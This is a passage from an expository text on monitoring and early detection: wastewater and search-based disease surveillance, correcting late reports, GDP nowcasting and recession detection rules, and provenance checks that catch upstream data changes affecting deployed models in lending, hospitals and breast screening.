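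Bibby, Bivins and colleagues (2021) made this argument early in the pandemic, in *Making waves*. They expected a modest lead where people could get quick tests on demand, and a longer one where testing was scarce or little used. *Wastewater-based Epidemiology for COVID-19 Surveillance and Beyond* notes that the lead shrank as countries improved their testing and reporting. Scarce testing also helps explain a long lead for influenza in Ottawa. According to *Municipal and neighbourhood level wastewater surveillance and subtyping*, the city's rules mostly limited influenza tests to children in emergency rooms, hospital inpatients, and people in institutions, so infections could spread among other residents for some time before reaching anyone eligible for a test.

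Testing can also change suddenly. *When Testing Went Quiet, the Sewers Kept Talking* (2026) covers five years of data from Munich. The amount of virus in sewage per reported case stayed near its baseline while testing was widespread, then rose markedly after mandatory testing ended in March 2023. It fell again in the colder months, when more people with symptoms sought tests. After mandatory testing ended, relying on case reports would have meant underestimating infections, and forecasts of those reports based on the old ratio would have been too high.

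Mohring and colleagues avoided this problem by calibrating sewage data against their volunteers instead of reported cases. The conversion factor was 0.220 when they used data from January to April 2023 only, and 0.218 when they added the summer. They could then use sewage alone to reconstruct the share of people infected between late June and September. The accuracy depended on how they corrected for dilution. Their estimates were off by about 94 to 127 infections per 100,000 people when they compared the coronavirus with a plant virus that people excrete after eating peppers, and by over 430 when they used the volume of water instead.

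### False alarms and missed outbreaks

Sewage is less reliable for a single building than for a city. In the six Kentucky care homes, any trace of the virus counted as an alarm. A positive clinical test followed only 35% of alarms within a week, and sewage detected 31% of the infections that clinical tests found. Raising the threshold to 250 copies per millilitre increased the share of correct alarms to 75% but reduced the share of infections detected to 11.5%. Clinical testing was patchy, so some of the apparent false alarms may have reflected real infections.

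Investigators found that other errors depended on whose waste reached the sampling probe. One Friday, a sewage sample from a care home with no known infections was strongly positive. Staff tested every resident and employee over the weekend and found nobody infected. The probe had drifted into a channel that also carried sewage from a neighbouring apartment block, where there were cases. At another home, sewage gave only an intermittent signal during a cluster of ten infections, because six residents wore incontinence briefs.

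At the New York school, 27 of the 28 samples contained traces of the virus, so a positive result carried almost no information. Raising an alarm only when a sample had enough virus to measure was more useful. This detected 88% of the weeks with a case, and 78% of the alarms were correct.

Old infections also cause false alarms. *Wastewater Surveillance Data as a Complement to Emergency Department Visit Data* reports that influenza and RSV often appeared in the sewage of three Wisconsin cities before emergency visits rose, but remained detectable for up to three months after the visits declined. During that time, a positive sample is weak evidence that a new wave has begun.

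### Google Flu Trends

Surveillance based on web searches needs no laboratory. In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used the volume of certain searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The CDC published the actual share, based on sentinel clinics, with a lag of one to two weeks.

Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised the service. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) showed that the revised version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. Its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple forecast based on the season and the CDC's delayed figures. Combining Google's estimates with that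 forecast reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches contained useful information.

Lazer and colleagues suggest two main causes, the first of which was overfitting. Google had picked its search terms from 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 data points, so some were bound to match by chance. Its engineers had to remove terms about high-school basketball, whose season overlaps with flu season. The model had partly learned to detect winter, which would explain why it missed a pandemic that began in spring.

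The other probable cause was a set of changes to the search engine. In 2011, Google began to suggest related searches, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. Alarming news coverage may have had the same effect. The errors also persisted from week to week, so Google could have corrected many of them by comparing its estimates with the delayed CDC figures.

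### Do extra indicators improve forecasts?

An indicator that leads case counts won't improve a forecast if recent case counts already contain the same information. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) therefore measured how much five indicators added to a forecast based on past cases. Three came from medical insurance claims, one from a survey that asked people whether they knew anyone nearby who was ill, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste.

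Let Y(t) be average daily cases per 100,000 people over the week ending on day t, and let X(t) be the indicator. The central forecast for a days ahead was

Ŷ(t + a) = α + β₀Y(t) + β₁Y(t − 7) + β₂Y(t − 14) + γ₀X(t) + γ₁X(t − 7) + γ₂X(t − 14)

The comparison model left out the three terms with X. McDonald and colleagues refitted both models every day on the latest 21 days of data from 306 US regions, and forecast 7 to 21 days ahead from June to December 2020. Except for the Google series, each forecast used the data as they stood on the forecast date.

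Most of the indicators improved the forecasts modestly. The best models were about 20% better than assuming that cases would stay level, and about 10% better at the longest range. Replacing the indicators with random noise removed the gains, so the improvement was real. The indicators helped most when cases were flat or falling, when warning matters least. In upswings, some of the claims data made forecasts worse. This may be because the indicators' lead over cases was also weaker in upswings, as McDonald and colleagues found.

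Google searches were the only indicator that improved the average forecast when cases were rising. But the test gave this series an unrealistic advantage by using its final values with no delay, when Google actually published it at least a week late throughout 2020. The series was also available for only about a third of the regions on average.

Using finalised data instead of the data available at the time made performance look up to 10% better and changed the ranking of the indicators. Two of the claims series measured the same thing and did equally well on finalised data, but on the data available at the time, one of them was hardly better than no indicator because its early values were later revised so much.

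### Correcting for late reports

Insurance claims for a given day keep arriving for weeks, so the latest figures are always too low. Epidemiologists call the later additions *backfill*. Case reports have the same gap, as do a bank's figures for recent loan defaults. If the delay is stable, the correction is simple. Let n be the number of cases reported so far and F(d) the share that usually arrives within d weeks. The estimated total is

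N̂ = n / F(d)

Suppose 40% of cases usually arrive within one week of the first symptoms, 70% within two, 90% within three and all within four.

| Weeks since symptoms began | Reported so far | Usual share reported | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| 3 | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| 2 | 42 | 70% | 60 |
| 1 | 30 | 40% | 75 |

The reported counts suggest that the outbreak has passed its peak, but the corrected counts show it growing every week. The latest estimate is also the least certain. Even if the 40% is exactly right, chance variation in how many cases are reported early gives the estimate of 75 a standard error of about 11.

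The method fails when the delay changes. In each of the following situations, the agency receives 30 reports in the first week and estimates 75 cases.

| Situation | True cases | Share reported within a week | Reports | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual delay | 75 | 40% | 30 | 75 |
| Faster electronic reporting | 50 | 60% | 30 | 75 |
| Overwhelmed laboratories | 120 | 25% | 30 | 75 |

The last situation is the most dangerous because a large outbreak can slow the laboratories down, making the estimate too low just when cases are rising fastest.

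The agency can check the delay by following the same group of cases for another week. With the usual delay, 30 reports should grow to about 52. If the overwhelmed laboratories have reported half of the 120 cases by then, the count will be 60. The eight extra reports are a warning sign, but chance could easily produce them. With ten times as many cases, the gap would be hard to explain by chance. Either way, the agency learns about the change in delay at least a week late.

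How well the correction works also depends on the kind of revision. McDonald and colleagues describe the backfill in claims data as large but regular, and expect correcting for it would improve their forecasts. Revisions to case counts were erratic. Around Charlotte, North Carolina, a spike stayed in the published case rate until a major correction on 19 October 2020 lowered it and changed the earlier figures. A table of usual delays could not have predicted that correction.

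## How do central banks estimate the present and spot recessions?

Central banks also have to work with late and incomplete reports. They set interest rates to suit the current state of the economy, but its main measure, gross domestic product (GDP), covers a quarter at a time and comes out after the quarter has ended. According to *Nowcasting with daily data* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2011), the first US figure takes about a month, and the euro area's takes two to three weeks longer. In mid-August, US officials therefore have a provisional figure for April to June and no figure for the current quarter. They also have dozens of other series, such as business surveys, job counts and retail sales, and a nowcast combines these to estimate the missing figure.

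### The dynamic factor model

Jobs, orders and sales tend to rise and fall together. The *dynamic factor model*, a standard tool for nowcasting, therefore assumes that a few hidden *factors* drive them all. Let yₜ be the list of series in month t and fₜ the factors. The model has two equations:

yₜ = μ + Λfₜ + eₜ

fₜ = Afₜ₋₁ + uₜ

In the first equation, each series equals its average μ, plus the factors multiplied by its *loadings* Λ, plus its own noise e. In the second equation, this month's factors equal last month's multiplied by A, plus a new shock u. Many versions use several earlier months. Economists estimate μ, Λ and A from past data.

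Suppose there is one factor, the general strength of the economy, and three series:

- Business survey index = 50 + 4f + noise
- New jobs, in thousands = 150 + 100f + noise
- GDP growth, in % = 2 + 1.5f + noise

In a month with f = −1, the model predicts a survey index of 46, 50,000 new jobs and GDP growth of 0.5%. If A is 0.8, the model predicts f = −0.8 for the following month, before any new data arrive.

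Nobody observes f directly, so economists estimate it with the *Kalman filter*. The filter first predicts f from last month's estimate, then uses that prediction to predict each series. When the actual figure for a series comes out, the filter moves its estimate of f part of the way towards the value that would explain the figure. The correction is larger if the series has little noise or if the estimate of f was already uncertain.

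The filter also copes with series that end on different dates, which economists call the "jagged edge" of the data. On 20 August, for example, a US dataset typically looks like this:

| Series | Latest period available |
|---|---|
| New York manufacturing survey | August |
| New jobs | July |
| Retail sales | July |
| Exports | June |
| GDP | April to June |

The filter first corrects its prediction for August using only the survey, then improves that estimate as the other figures come in. It treats GDP as a monthly series with most of its values missing.

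Economists at the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors began the first such project in 2003, and other central banks followed. Bańbura and colleagues admit that the model is misspecified, since it treats the noise in different series as unrelated, but they cite proofs that this does little harm when there are many series.

### How a release moves the nowcast

Because the model predicts every series, economists can compute how far each new figure differs from its prediction. They call this difference the *news*. The nowcast then changes by

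revision = Σ bⱼ × (actual figureⱼ − predicted figureⱼ)

where bⱼ is the weight of series j. If a figure matches its prediction exactly, the nowcast stays the same.

In the three-series example, suppose the month starts with an estimate of f = 0 and a standard error of 0.5, so that the nowcast for GDP growth is 2%. The survey's noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. With P = 0.5² = 0.25 as the variance of the estimate of f, the weight of the survey is

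b = 1.5 × 4P / (4²P + 3²) = 0.115

The survey comes out first, at 46 instead of the predicted 50. The job figures follow, with noise of 50,000.

| Release | Predicted | Actual | News | Weight | Effect on nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey index | 50 | 46 | −4 | 0.115 | −0.46 points |
| New jobs (thousands) | 119 | 130 | +11 | 0.0061 | +0.07 points |

The nowcast falls to about 1.5% and then rises to 1.6%. The 130,000 jobs figure is below the average of 150,000, but it still raises the nowcast because the poor survey had already lowered the prediction to 119,000. The order of release also affects the weights. If the job figures had come first, they would have reduced the uncertainty about f, and the survey's weight would have been only 0.068. Bańbura and colleagues report that, in practice, surveys likewise improve the nowcast early in the quarter but matter much less once figures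 such as industrial production arrive.

For example, the New York Fed reports that its nowcast fell by 0.6 percentage points on 7 July 2023, after weak manufacturing surveys and trade figures.

These methods give little warning of the future. Bańbura and colleagues report that only very short-horizon GDP forecasts, mainly those for the current quarter, are much better than assuming constant growth. The methods let central banks estimate GDP at most a few months before the statistical office publishes its figure.

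### The suspension of the New York Fed's nowcast

The weights come from past data, so they are right only while the economy behaves as it did before. A surprise can also mean something different than usual, as in 2025, when gold imports distorted the estimates from the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model.

The New York Fed launched its weekly nowcast in April 2016. *Macroeconomic nowcasting and forecasting with big data*, by Bok, Caratelli and colleagues, places the nowcast's model in the longer history of tracking the economy. The bank suspended publication in September 2021 because of the uncertainty around the pandemic and the volatile data that came with it. Citigroup publishes an index of how far economic data beat or miss forecasts. The standard deviation of its weekly figures for the G10 economies had risen from 7.5 before the pandemic to 17, according to a Reuters column by McGeever (2021).

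A model with fixed weights responds in proportion, so a surprise ten times as large moves the nowcast ten times as far. Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella had developed a nowcasting model that allows for changing uncertainty and occasional extreme values, and the New York Fed adopted similar features when it relaunched its nowcast in September 2023. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the new model, which has 35 series, including GDP itself. The spread of the noise and of the factor shocks can now change over time. The model can also treat a single month's shock as an outlier and multiply the shock's usual spread by a number between 2 and 5.

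In the example above, multiplying the survey's noise by 5 would cut its weight from 0.115 to 0.0066, so even a very odd reading would barely move the nowcast. But an odd reading may reflect a real change in the economy. The model distinguishes noise from real change by whether large errors appear in one series or across related ones. If they are confined to one series, the model raises its estimate of that series' noise. If they appear across related series, it raises the volatility of the factor those series share, which lets new figures move the nowcast further.

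To test the new model, Almuzara and colleagues reran it on the data available in each past week. From 2006 to 2019, its final nowcasts had a mean squared error of 1.3 against the first official GDP figure, compared with 1.5 for the old model. From late 2020 to early 2023, the new model's error was 7.7, equivalent to a typical miss of 2.8 percentage points. For January to March 2022, for example, its final nowcast was 4.1% and the official figure was −1.4%. Across the whole period, nowcasts made a month earlier had a smaller error, 6.5, so the last month of data did not help, though this comparison covers only ten quarters. Almuzara and colleagues do not give the old model's errors after 2019, so they provide no direct evidence of how much the new features help in the conditions that led to the suspension.

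The reconstructed nowcast for April to June 2020 first turned negative on 3 April, at −2.2%. In early May, after the number of jobs had fallen by 20 million, it dropped to −143.1%, which is impossible because output cannot fall by more than 100%. It then recovered to a final −36.6%, compared with a first official figure of −32.9%. The official figure lay outside the nowcast's 68% probability band, which was only 2.8 points wide.

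Even the first negative reading depended partly on hindsight. It came when the model's quarterly re-estimation introduced a "COVID" factor, active from March to September 2020. Nobody could have known in April 2020 that the model would need such a factor, or when to switch it off. Almuzara and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques are more recent, and call the results "historical reconstructions".

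A nowcast is therefore a deployed model like the lender's, and its world can change too. Lockdowns and relief payments changed how jobs, spending and output moved together. A related problem, known to economists as the Lucas critique, is that such relationships break down when policy changes. Economists have one advantage over the lender, because they learn the true outcome within weeks of the quarter's end. Without waiting for a GDP figure, they can also monitor the size of the news, which grows as soon as the model's predictions start to fail.

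### Why official recession dates come late

One bad quarter may be a passing shock, so this quarter's growth is not enough to tell whether a recession has begun. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides the official dates. It waits until later data are unlikely to overturn its decision. Michaillat (2025), in *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, calculates that since 1978 the committee's announcements have come an average of 6.3 months after a recession began. The delays ranged from three months in 2020 to eleven months in 2008. Japan's official dates take 26.5 months on average, according to Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data*.

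Statistical models, which were supposed to be quicker, did badly in 2008, as James Hamilton documented in a 2011 review that Michaillat quotes. Experts also made mistakes. In August 2008, Edward Leamer circulated a paper arguing that there was no chance the US economy was in recession, although a recession had begun that January.

Even the New York Fed's newer model would have been slow. When Almuzara and colleagues ran it on data from 2008, its nowcast of fourth-quarter growth rose to 2.7% on 10 October, more than three weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed. The nowcast rose because import prices were lower than predicted, and in this model cheaper imports usually accompany stronger growth. In late 2008, they were probably also a symptom of collapsing demand. The final nowcast was −2.6%, and the revised official figure was −6.3%.

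### Regime-switching models

A *regime-switching model* estimates directly whether the economy is in an expansion or a recession. It assumes that the data follow one distribution in expansions and another in recessions, and that the economy moves between these hidden states with fixed probabilities. After each new figure, it updates the probability of a recession by Bayes' rule. This is essentially Shiryaev's calculation, except that the economy can switch back.

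Suppose an expansion has a 5% chance of ending in any quarter and a recession has a 25% chance. After a long expansion, the next GDP figure is eight times as probable in a recession as in an expansion. The probability of a recession rises from 5% to (0.05 × 8) / (0.05 × 8 + 0.95), or about 30%. If the following quarter's figure is equally bad, the probability rises to 73%. By then, two quarters and a month for publication have passed, so the model is no faster than the NBER.

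More series can help. If ten monthly series each gave a reading twice as probable in a recession as in an expansion, and their errors were independent, the ten readings together would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable. A single month of data would then raise the probability of a recession from 5% to 98%. Urga and Wang (2023), in *Estimation and Inference for High Dimensional Factor Model with Regime Switching*, similarly prove that in factor models, as the number of series grows, one observation after the switch is enough to identify the new regime. With few series, it takes more observations.

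However, their proof requires the loadings to switch in all regimes, at the same time for every series, so that the series respond differently to the factors. If only the average level of the factors falls, no number of series is enough. Adding series that are low for the same reason makes the estimate of f more precise, but it doesn't add independent evidence of a recession, and a low f can also occur in an expansion.

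### Why data vintages matter

Testing a recession rule on vintages, the data as they stood at the time, can give different results from testing it on revised GDP figures. For the last quarter of 2008, the first official estimate of GDP growth was −3.8% and the third was −6.3%. A rule with a threshold of −5% would have detected the slump in the revised data but missed it in the first release. Michaillat notes that early vintages of GDP also did not clearly show the 2001 recession.

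The Philadelphia Fed's archive of GDP vintages makes fairer tests possible. Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, used it to build 4,356 indicators of how far output had fallen from its recent peak. They combined these with many thresholds and found 137,457 rules that would have detected all 12 recessions from 1947 to 2021 without a false alarm. The two they selected date the start of a recession about three months late on average. Because Sikand and Zhang chose the rules for their success on those same recessions, that success is weak evidence of how they would do on the next one. The rules also gave no alarms from 2022 to 2025, a period outside the data used to choose them.

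### Unemployment and vacancies

Some of the best recession detectors use labour-market data, which arrive monthly and change little after publication. The *Sahm rule*, named after the economist Claudia Sahm, signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the past twelve months. It has worked well in the United States since 1960. Sikand and Zhang found that it detected only 4 of 11 recessions in Japan, where unemployment moves much less.

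Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez improved on it by adding job vacancies, which fall in recessions. Their indicator is the smaller of the rise in the unemployment rate and the fall in the vacancy rate. If unemployment rises by 0.6 percentage points because many people start looking for work, but vacancies fall by only 0.1, the indicator is 0.1. A random jump in one series can't trigger the alarm alone, so the threshold can be set lower and the alarm comes earlier.

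### The frontier between anticipation and precision

Michaillat searched by computer among many ways to smooth and combine the two series. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, found over two million rules that would have detected all 15 US recessions from 1929 to 2021 with no false alarms. Since none of these rules made an error, Michaillat compared them by timing. For each rule, let μ be the mean and σ the standard deviation of the number of months from the start of a recession to the alarm. A lower μ means more *anticipation*, and a lower σ means more *precision*.

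The *anticipation-precision frontier* consists of the rules that no other rule beats on both measures. One rule on it has μ = 3.2 and σ = 1.8, and another has μ = 1.5 and σ = 2.2. The second signals earlier on average, but its timing varies more. A policymaker can choose between them by minimising μ + λσ, where λ is the number of months of delay they would accept to reduce σ by one month. With λ = 1, the totals are 5.0 and 3.7, so the second rule is better. The first is better if λ exceeds 4.25. A government that needs months to pass a relief package would have a low λ, and one that can act quickly but fears acting at the wrong time would have a high λ.

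The rule at the far end of the frontier raised its alarms an average of 273 months (about 23 years) early, with a standard deviation of 130 months. It raised the right number of alarms, but too early to be useful. Michaillat therefore kept only seven rules, all with standard deviations below three months. These rules detected recessions an average of 2.2 months after they began.

To turn an alarm into a probability, Michaillat assumed that the timing errors follow a normal distribution. For a rule with a mean error of 2.2 months and a standard deviation of 1.9 months, the probability that the recession has already started is 88% when the alarm sounds and 95% a month later. The calculation assumes that no alarm is false, because the rules had never been wrong in the past, so the probability always climbs towards 100% after an alarm.

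In May 2025, the seven rules together gave a 71% probability that the United States was in recession. That figure was the share of the rules, five of seven, that had raised an alarm in the previous two years. By October 2026, the NBER had not dated a recession to that period.

### The October 2026 detector

Michaillat's revised version, from October 2026, gives each rule two thresholds. The recession probability rises above zero when the indicator crosses the lower threshold (the *early warning*) and reaches 100% when it crosses the upper one (the *final warning*). Of 95,832 indicators, 1,028 could separate all 15 recessions from every other period up to the end of 2025.

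With so many candidates and only 15 recessions, some could fit by luck, as Google's search terms did. Michaillat had checked for this in the first version by testing whether the algorithm could detect the deaths of 15 US first ladies. The standard deviation of its timing errors was over 40 years, so its success with recessions was not just a product of the large search. The revised version adds a stricter check by simulating what the algorithm would have done since 1978, choosing each rule using only episodes that were already over.

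| Recession began | Early warning | Final warning | NBER announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | February 1980 | June 1980 | June 1980 |
| August 1981 | November 1981 | June 1982 | January 1982 |
| August 1990 | August 1990 | November 1990 | April 1991 |
| April 2001 | April 2001 | July 2001 | November 2001 |
| January 2008 | April 2008 | August 2008 | December 2008 |
| March 2020 | April 2020 | May 2020 | June 2020 |

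On average, the early warning came 1.2 months after a recession began and 5.2 months before the NBER announced it. The final warning came only 1.5 months before the announcement, and in 1982 it came five months after the announcement.

The usable lead is somewhat shorter, because each month's data come out in the first week of the next month. The final warning for May 2020, for example, would have arrived only days before the NBER's announcement on 8 June. The simulation also includes some hindsight, because its vacancy figures before 2001 come from counts of job advertisements that economists later adjusted to match a modern survey.

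### Why the earliest rules did worst

Michaillat compared 34 methods for choosing which of the error-free rules to trust with the next recession, testing each method on seven past episodes whose data it had not yet used. Six covered recessions, and the seventh was the labour-market slowdown of 2023–2024, which was not a recession. For the recessions, the score, where lower is better, is the sum of the monthly gaps between the estimated recession probability and 100%. For the slowdown, it is the sum of the monthly probabilities over 24 months.

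| Rule chosen for | Average of six recession tests | 2023–2024 slowdown | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest early warnings | 5.4 | 23.0 | 7.9 |
| Earliest final warnings | 3.2 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Widest gap between thresholds | 5.6 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

The rule that gave the earliest warnings in past data ranked last of all 34. During the slowdown it scored 23.0 out of a possible 24, meaning it indicated a recession with near certainty for almost two years. The seven methods that chose rules only by how early they warned took the bottom seven places. A rule can appear to warn very early in past data because its threshold is just above the largest false signal so far, but a slightly larger false signal would then trigger it.

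This result depends heavily on one episode. Before the slowdown, the same methods ranked in the middle. The score also favours rules that reach 100% quickly, so it gives little weight to the faint early signals a cautious official might want. Still, rules chosen for early final warnings also did better on the recessions.

Like the Sahm rule, the algorithm gave a false alarm in the slowdown. Its recession probability rose above zero in October 2023 and reached 100% in July 2024. The algorithm had used the same rule since 1995, and that rule had detected three recessions in a row before the NBER announced them. Retraining did not prevent the false alarm. A rule chosen in 1978 and never updated would have detected all six recessions, with early warnings 5.3 months before the NBER on average, and its probability would have peaked at only 42% in the slowdown. However, its final warning would have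 come later, 7.8 months after the start of a recession instead of 4.8.

The slowdown resembled a recession because unemployment rose and vacancies fell. But it began in an exceptionally tight labour market, with about two vacancies for every unemployed person, and ended with about one, which Michaillat counts as full employment. The rules measure changes from recent highs and lows, so they give the same signal whether the labour market is cooling from an unusually high level or falling into a slump.

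After the slowdown, the algorithm switched to a rule with thresholds of 0.47 and 0.53 percentage points. The new rule indicated no recession from January to August 2026. Its indicator had peaked at 0.47 during the slowdown's false alarm, only 0.06 points below the threshold at which the rule signals a recession with certainty.

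## Do changes in upstream data give early warning?

Every detector described so far can only detect a change after it appears in the data. But the people who produce the data often know about the change earlier. A hospital orders a new scanner months before installing it, and a statistics office that drops a city from its price survey usually publishes a notice.

*Data provenance* is the record of an input's source, the instrument that measured it, its definition, how it was collected and any later processing. For the bank's income field, the source is the applicant, the instrument is an online form, and the definition is yearly income before tax. The form asks every applicant for their income, and software fills in blanks with the median income for the applicant's job. If any of these changes, the field's meaning can change even though its name stays the same.

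| Upstream event | In lending | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| New device or software | The program that reads scanned payslips gets an update | Version number stored with each record |
| Recoded category | "Self-employed" splits into two codes | List of permitted values |
| Changed vendor | The bank switches credit bureaus | Mean and spread of the scores |
| Falling response rate | Fewer applicants answer an optional question about savings | Share of blanks |
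| New imputation rule | Software fills blanks with zero instead of the median | Share of the most common value |

According to *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026), owners of upstream data often rename columns, change their data types or drop them without notice, and the symptom usually appears several steps away from the cause. A practitioner quoted in *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) said a change to one database query could have caused damage "close to millions of euros".

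### Automatic checks

The simplest check compares each new batch of data with a *schema*, a written list of rules the data should follow. *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) describes how TensorFlow Data Validation, a tool from Google, does this. If a batch breaks a rule, either the data are wrong or the schema needs an update. The bank's schema might require income to be a number from 0 to 10 million and allow at most 2% of ages to be blank. A renamed column would fail this check in the first batch, before the model scored any applicants from it.

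A schema would not catch monthly income entered in the yearly field, because £3,000 is a possible yearly income. To catch this, the bank has to compare the batch with earlier ones. The method in *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) uses statistics such as completeness, the most frequent value, the mean and the standard deviation to stop models from retraining on corrupted data. Suppose the average income in a day's applications is usually £38,000, with a standard deviation of £1,500 from day to day. If the fault affects everyone, the average drops to about £3,200, which is 23 standard deviations below normal. If it affects only one branch with 2% of applications, the average falls by about £700, less than half a standard deviation, so the check misses it. Checking each branch separately would reveal the fault, but only if the bank records where each application came from.

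Writing rules by hand for thousands of columns is slow, so newer tools learn them. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) derives checks from a pipeline's own past batches, and substantially outperformed various commercial tools on 2,000 production pipelines. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) reports that existing tools gave many false alarms on text columns. For example, a tool that has seen only the reference numbers A-1001 to A-1999 might reject A-2000. Song's method uses a large collection of other data to infer a more general pattern, such as a letter, a hyphen and four digits. False alarms matter because they lead staff to stop reading alerts. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* cites a case study in which most engineering teams ignored their validation alerts.

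A value can also be out of date and still pass every check. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) examined a model that predicts organ failure in intensive care, partly from lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when circulation is poor. Among patients within eight hours of circulatory failure, the average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the last lactate result aged. A doctor could have taken the falling score as a sign of improvement. Researchers had tested for this effect before deployment and found little, because the test left out the periods when lactate readings were missing.

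Logs help only if someone reads them alongside the data. One team quoted in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* took a few months to notice that a filter had removed a quarter of its data. Another practitioner said their team recorded every configuration change but did not automatically match those changes to sharp shifts in the data.

### A new hospital record system

In 2008, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record software in its intensive care units. The code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045, and the other measurements got new codes too. A model that read heart rates from code 211 no longer received any.

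*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) measured the drop in performance on 21,877 intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012. The researchers trained models to predict from the first 24 hours of data whether a patient would die in intensive care. For each test year, they trained on all earlier years. They also tried a version in which experts had sorted the 181 codes into 68 clinical groups, so that both heart-rate codes counted as heart rate. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year.

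| Model | Original codes | Grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM neural network | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D neural network | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With yearly retraining, most models still recovered slowly, and GRU-D, which handles missing values explicitly, began to recover only after about two years of new data. Grouping the codes removed most of the loss for three of the four models. A monitor based on deaths would have shown a collapse without identifying its cause, whereas a schema check would have detected on the first day that every old code was blank. Nestor and colleagues did not test an alarm, but one would almost certainly have worked for a change this abrupt.

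Some upstream changes are announced long before they happen. In October 2015, US hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases for diagnosis codes, on a date the government had set 14 months earlier. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* followed a model of heart failure and stroke risk trained on data up to 2013. Its AUROC declined gradually, then rapidly from October to December 2015. Developers who had listed which inputs used the old codes could have prepared a translation in time. Translations also need checking, because *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* found that inputs still had different distributions in live use after careful mapping from historical records.

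### Software updates on breast scanners

A commercial model used in breast screening in Scotland had been flagging 8% to 13% of women each month for recall. After the manufacturer upgraded the software on four X-ray machines, at different times, the monthly rate on upgraded machines was 24% to 39%. The model had not changed, and human readers recalled about as many women as before. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) note in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that the upgrade changed the images' sharpness by an amount hardly visible to the human eye.

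The true outcomes would have been far too slow to reveal this, because a cancer that screening misses may not be found until the next appointment three years later. The rate of flagged women would have revealed it much sooner. By the CUSUM formula, a rise from 10% to 30% takes about 75 women to detect, or around a week's work for one machine, if false alarms average one per 100,000 women. The machine also writes its software version into each image file, so the change is visible in the first image after the update. Checking the version detects the change only about a week earlier than monitoring the model's outputs, but it also identifies the probable cause.

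Scanner records might also have given early warning of a problem with Google's breast-screening model. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set its threshold using data from 2016 and ran it silently at two London services in 2023. It flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, and the team raised the threshold after about two weeks. The model's flag rate had already differed by scanner in the 2016 data, at 10.9% on a newer type and 6.3% on an older one. Human readers' results also shifted between the two periods, so scanners may be only part of the explanation. The model ranked cases equally well in both periods, with an AUROC of 0.98, so adjusting the threshold was a suitable remedy. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*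 describes another screening programme, where separate thresholds for three devices cut flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

### Gold in the GDP nowcast

In the best-documented economic case, the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model failed even though no device or code had changed. The cause was a difference in definitions that had hardly mattered before.

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding spending, investment and exports, then subtracting imports. An imported car normally cancels out because it also counts as spending or as an addition to a dealer's stock. Kitco's *US economy contracts in the first quarter* (2025) explains that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, does not count gold purchases as spending or investment. The BEA therefore removes gold from imports too, but GDPNow subtracted imported gold without a matching addition to offset it.

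In early 2025, owners moved gold into the United States because they expected tariffs. Patrick Higgins, the economist who developed GDPNow, reports in *The Switch* that imports of gold bars rose from $2.08 billion in November 2024 to $28.69 billion in January. He admits he had trouble finding the surge in the official data. The main trade report has a line for gold but classed the bars as "finished metal shapes". A second measure, which the BEA releases 90 minutes later, reclassifies them as gold.

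In *GDPNow*, Pendered writes that an advance trade report on 28 February included the surge but did not separate out gold, and that the nowcast for the first quarter fell from 2.3% to −1.5%. The full report on 6 March confirmed the cause, and the Atlanta Fed began to publish a second version of the nowcast without gold. *Q1 GDP Tracking* (Calculated Risk, 2025) reproduces Higgins's note from the following day, and Higgins's *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* gives the final figures.

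| Date in 2025 | New data | Standard nowcast | Without gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Advance trade report | −1.5% | Not yet published |
| 6 March | Full trade report | −2.4% | −0.4% |
| 7 March | Jobs report | −1.6% | 0.4% |
| 29 April | Final nowcast | −2.7% | −1.5% |

The first official estimate, in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 1st Quarter 2025 (Advance Estimate)* (2025), was −0.3%. Removing gold therefore halved the final error, from 2.4 percentage points to 1.2.

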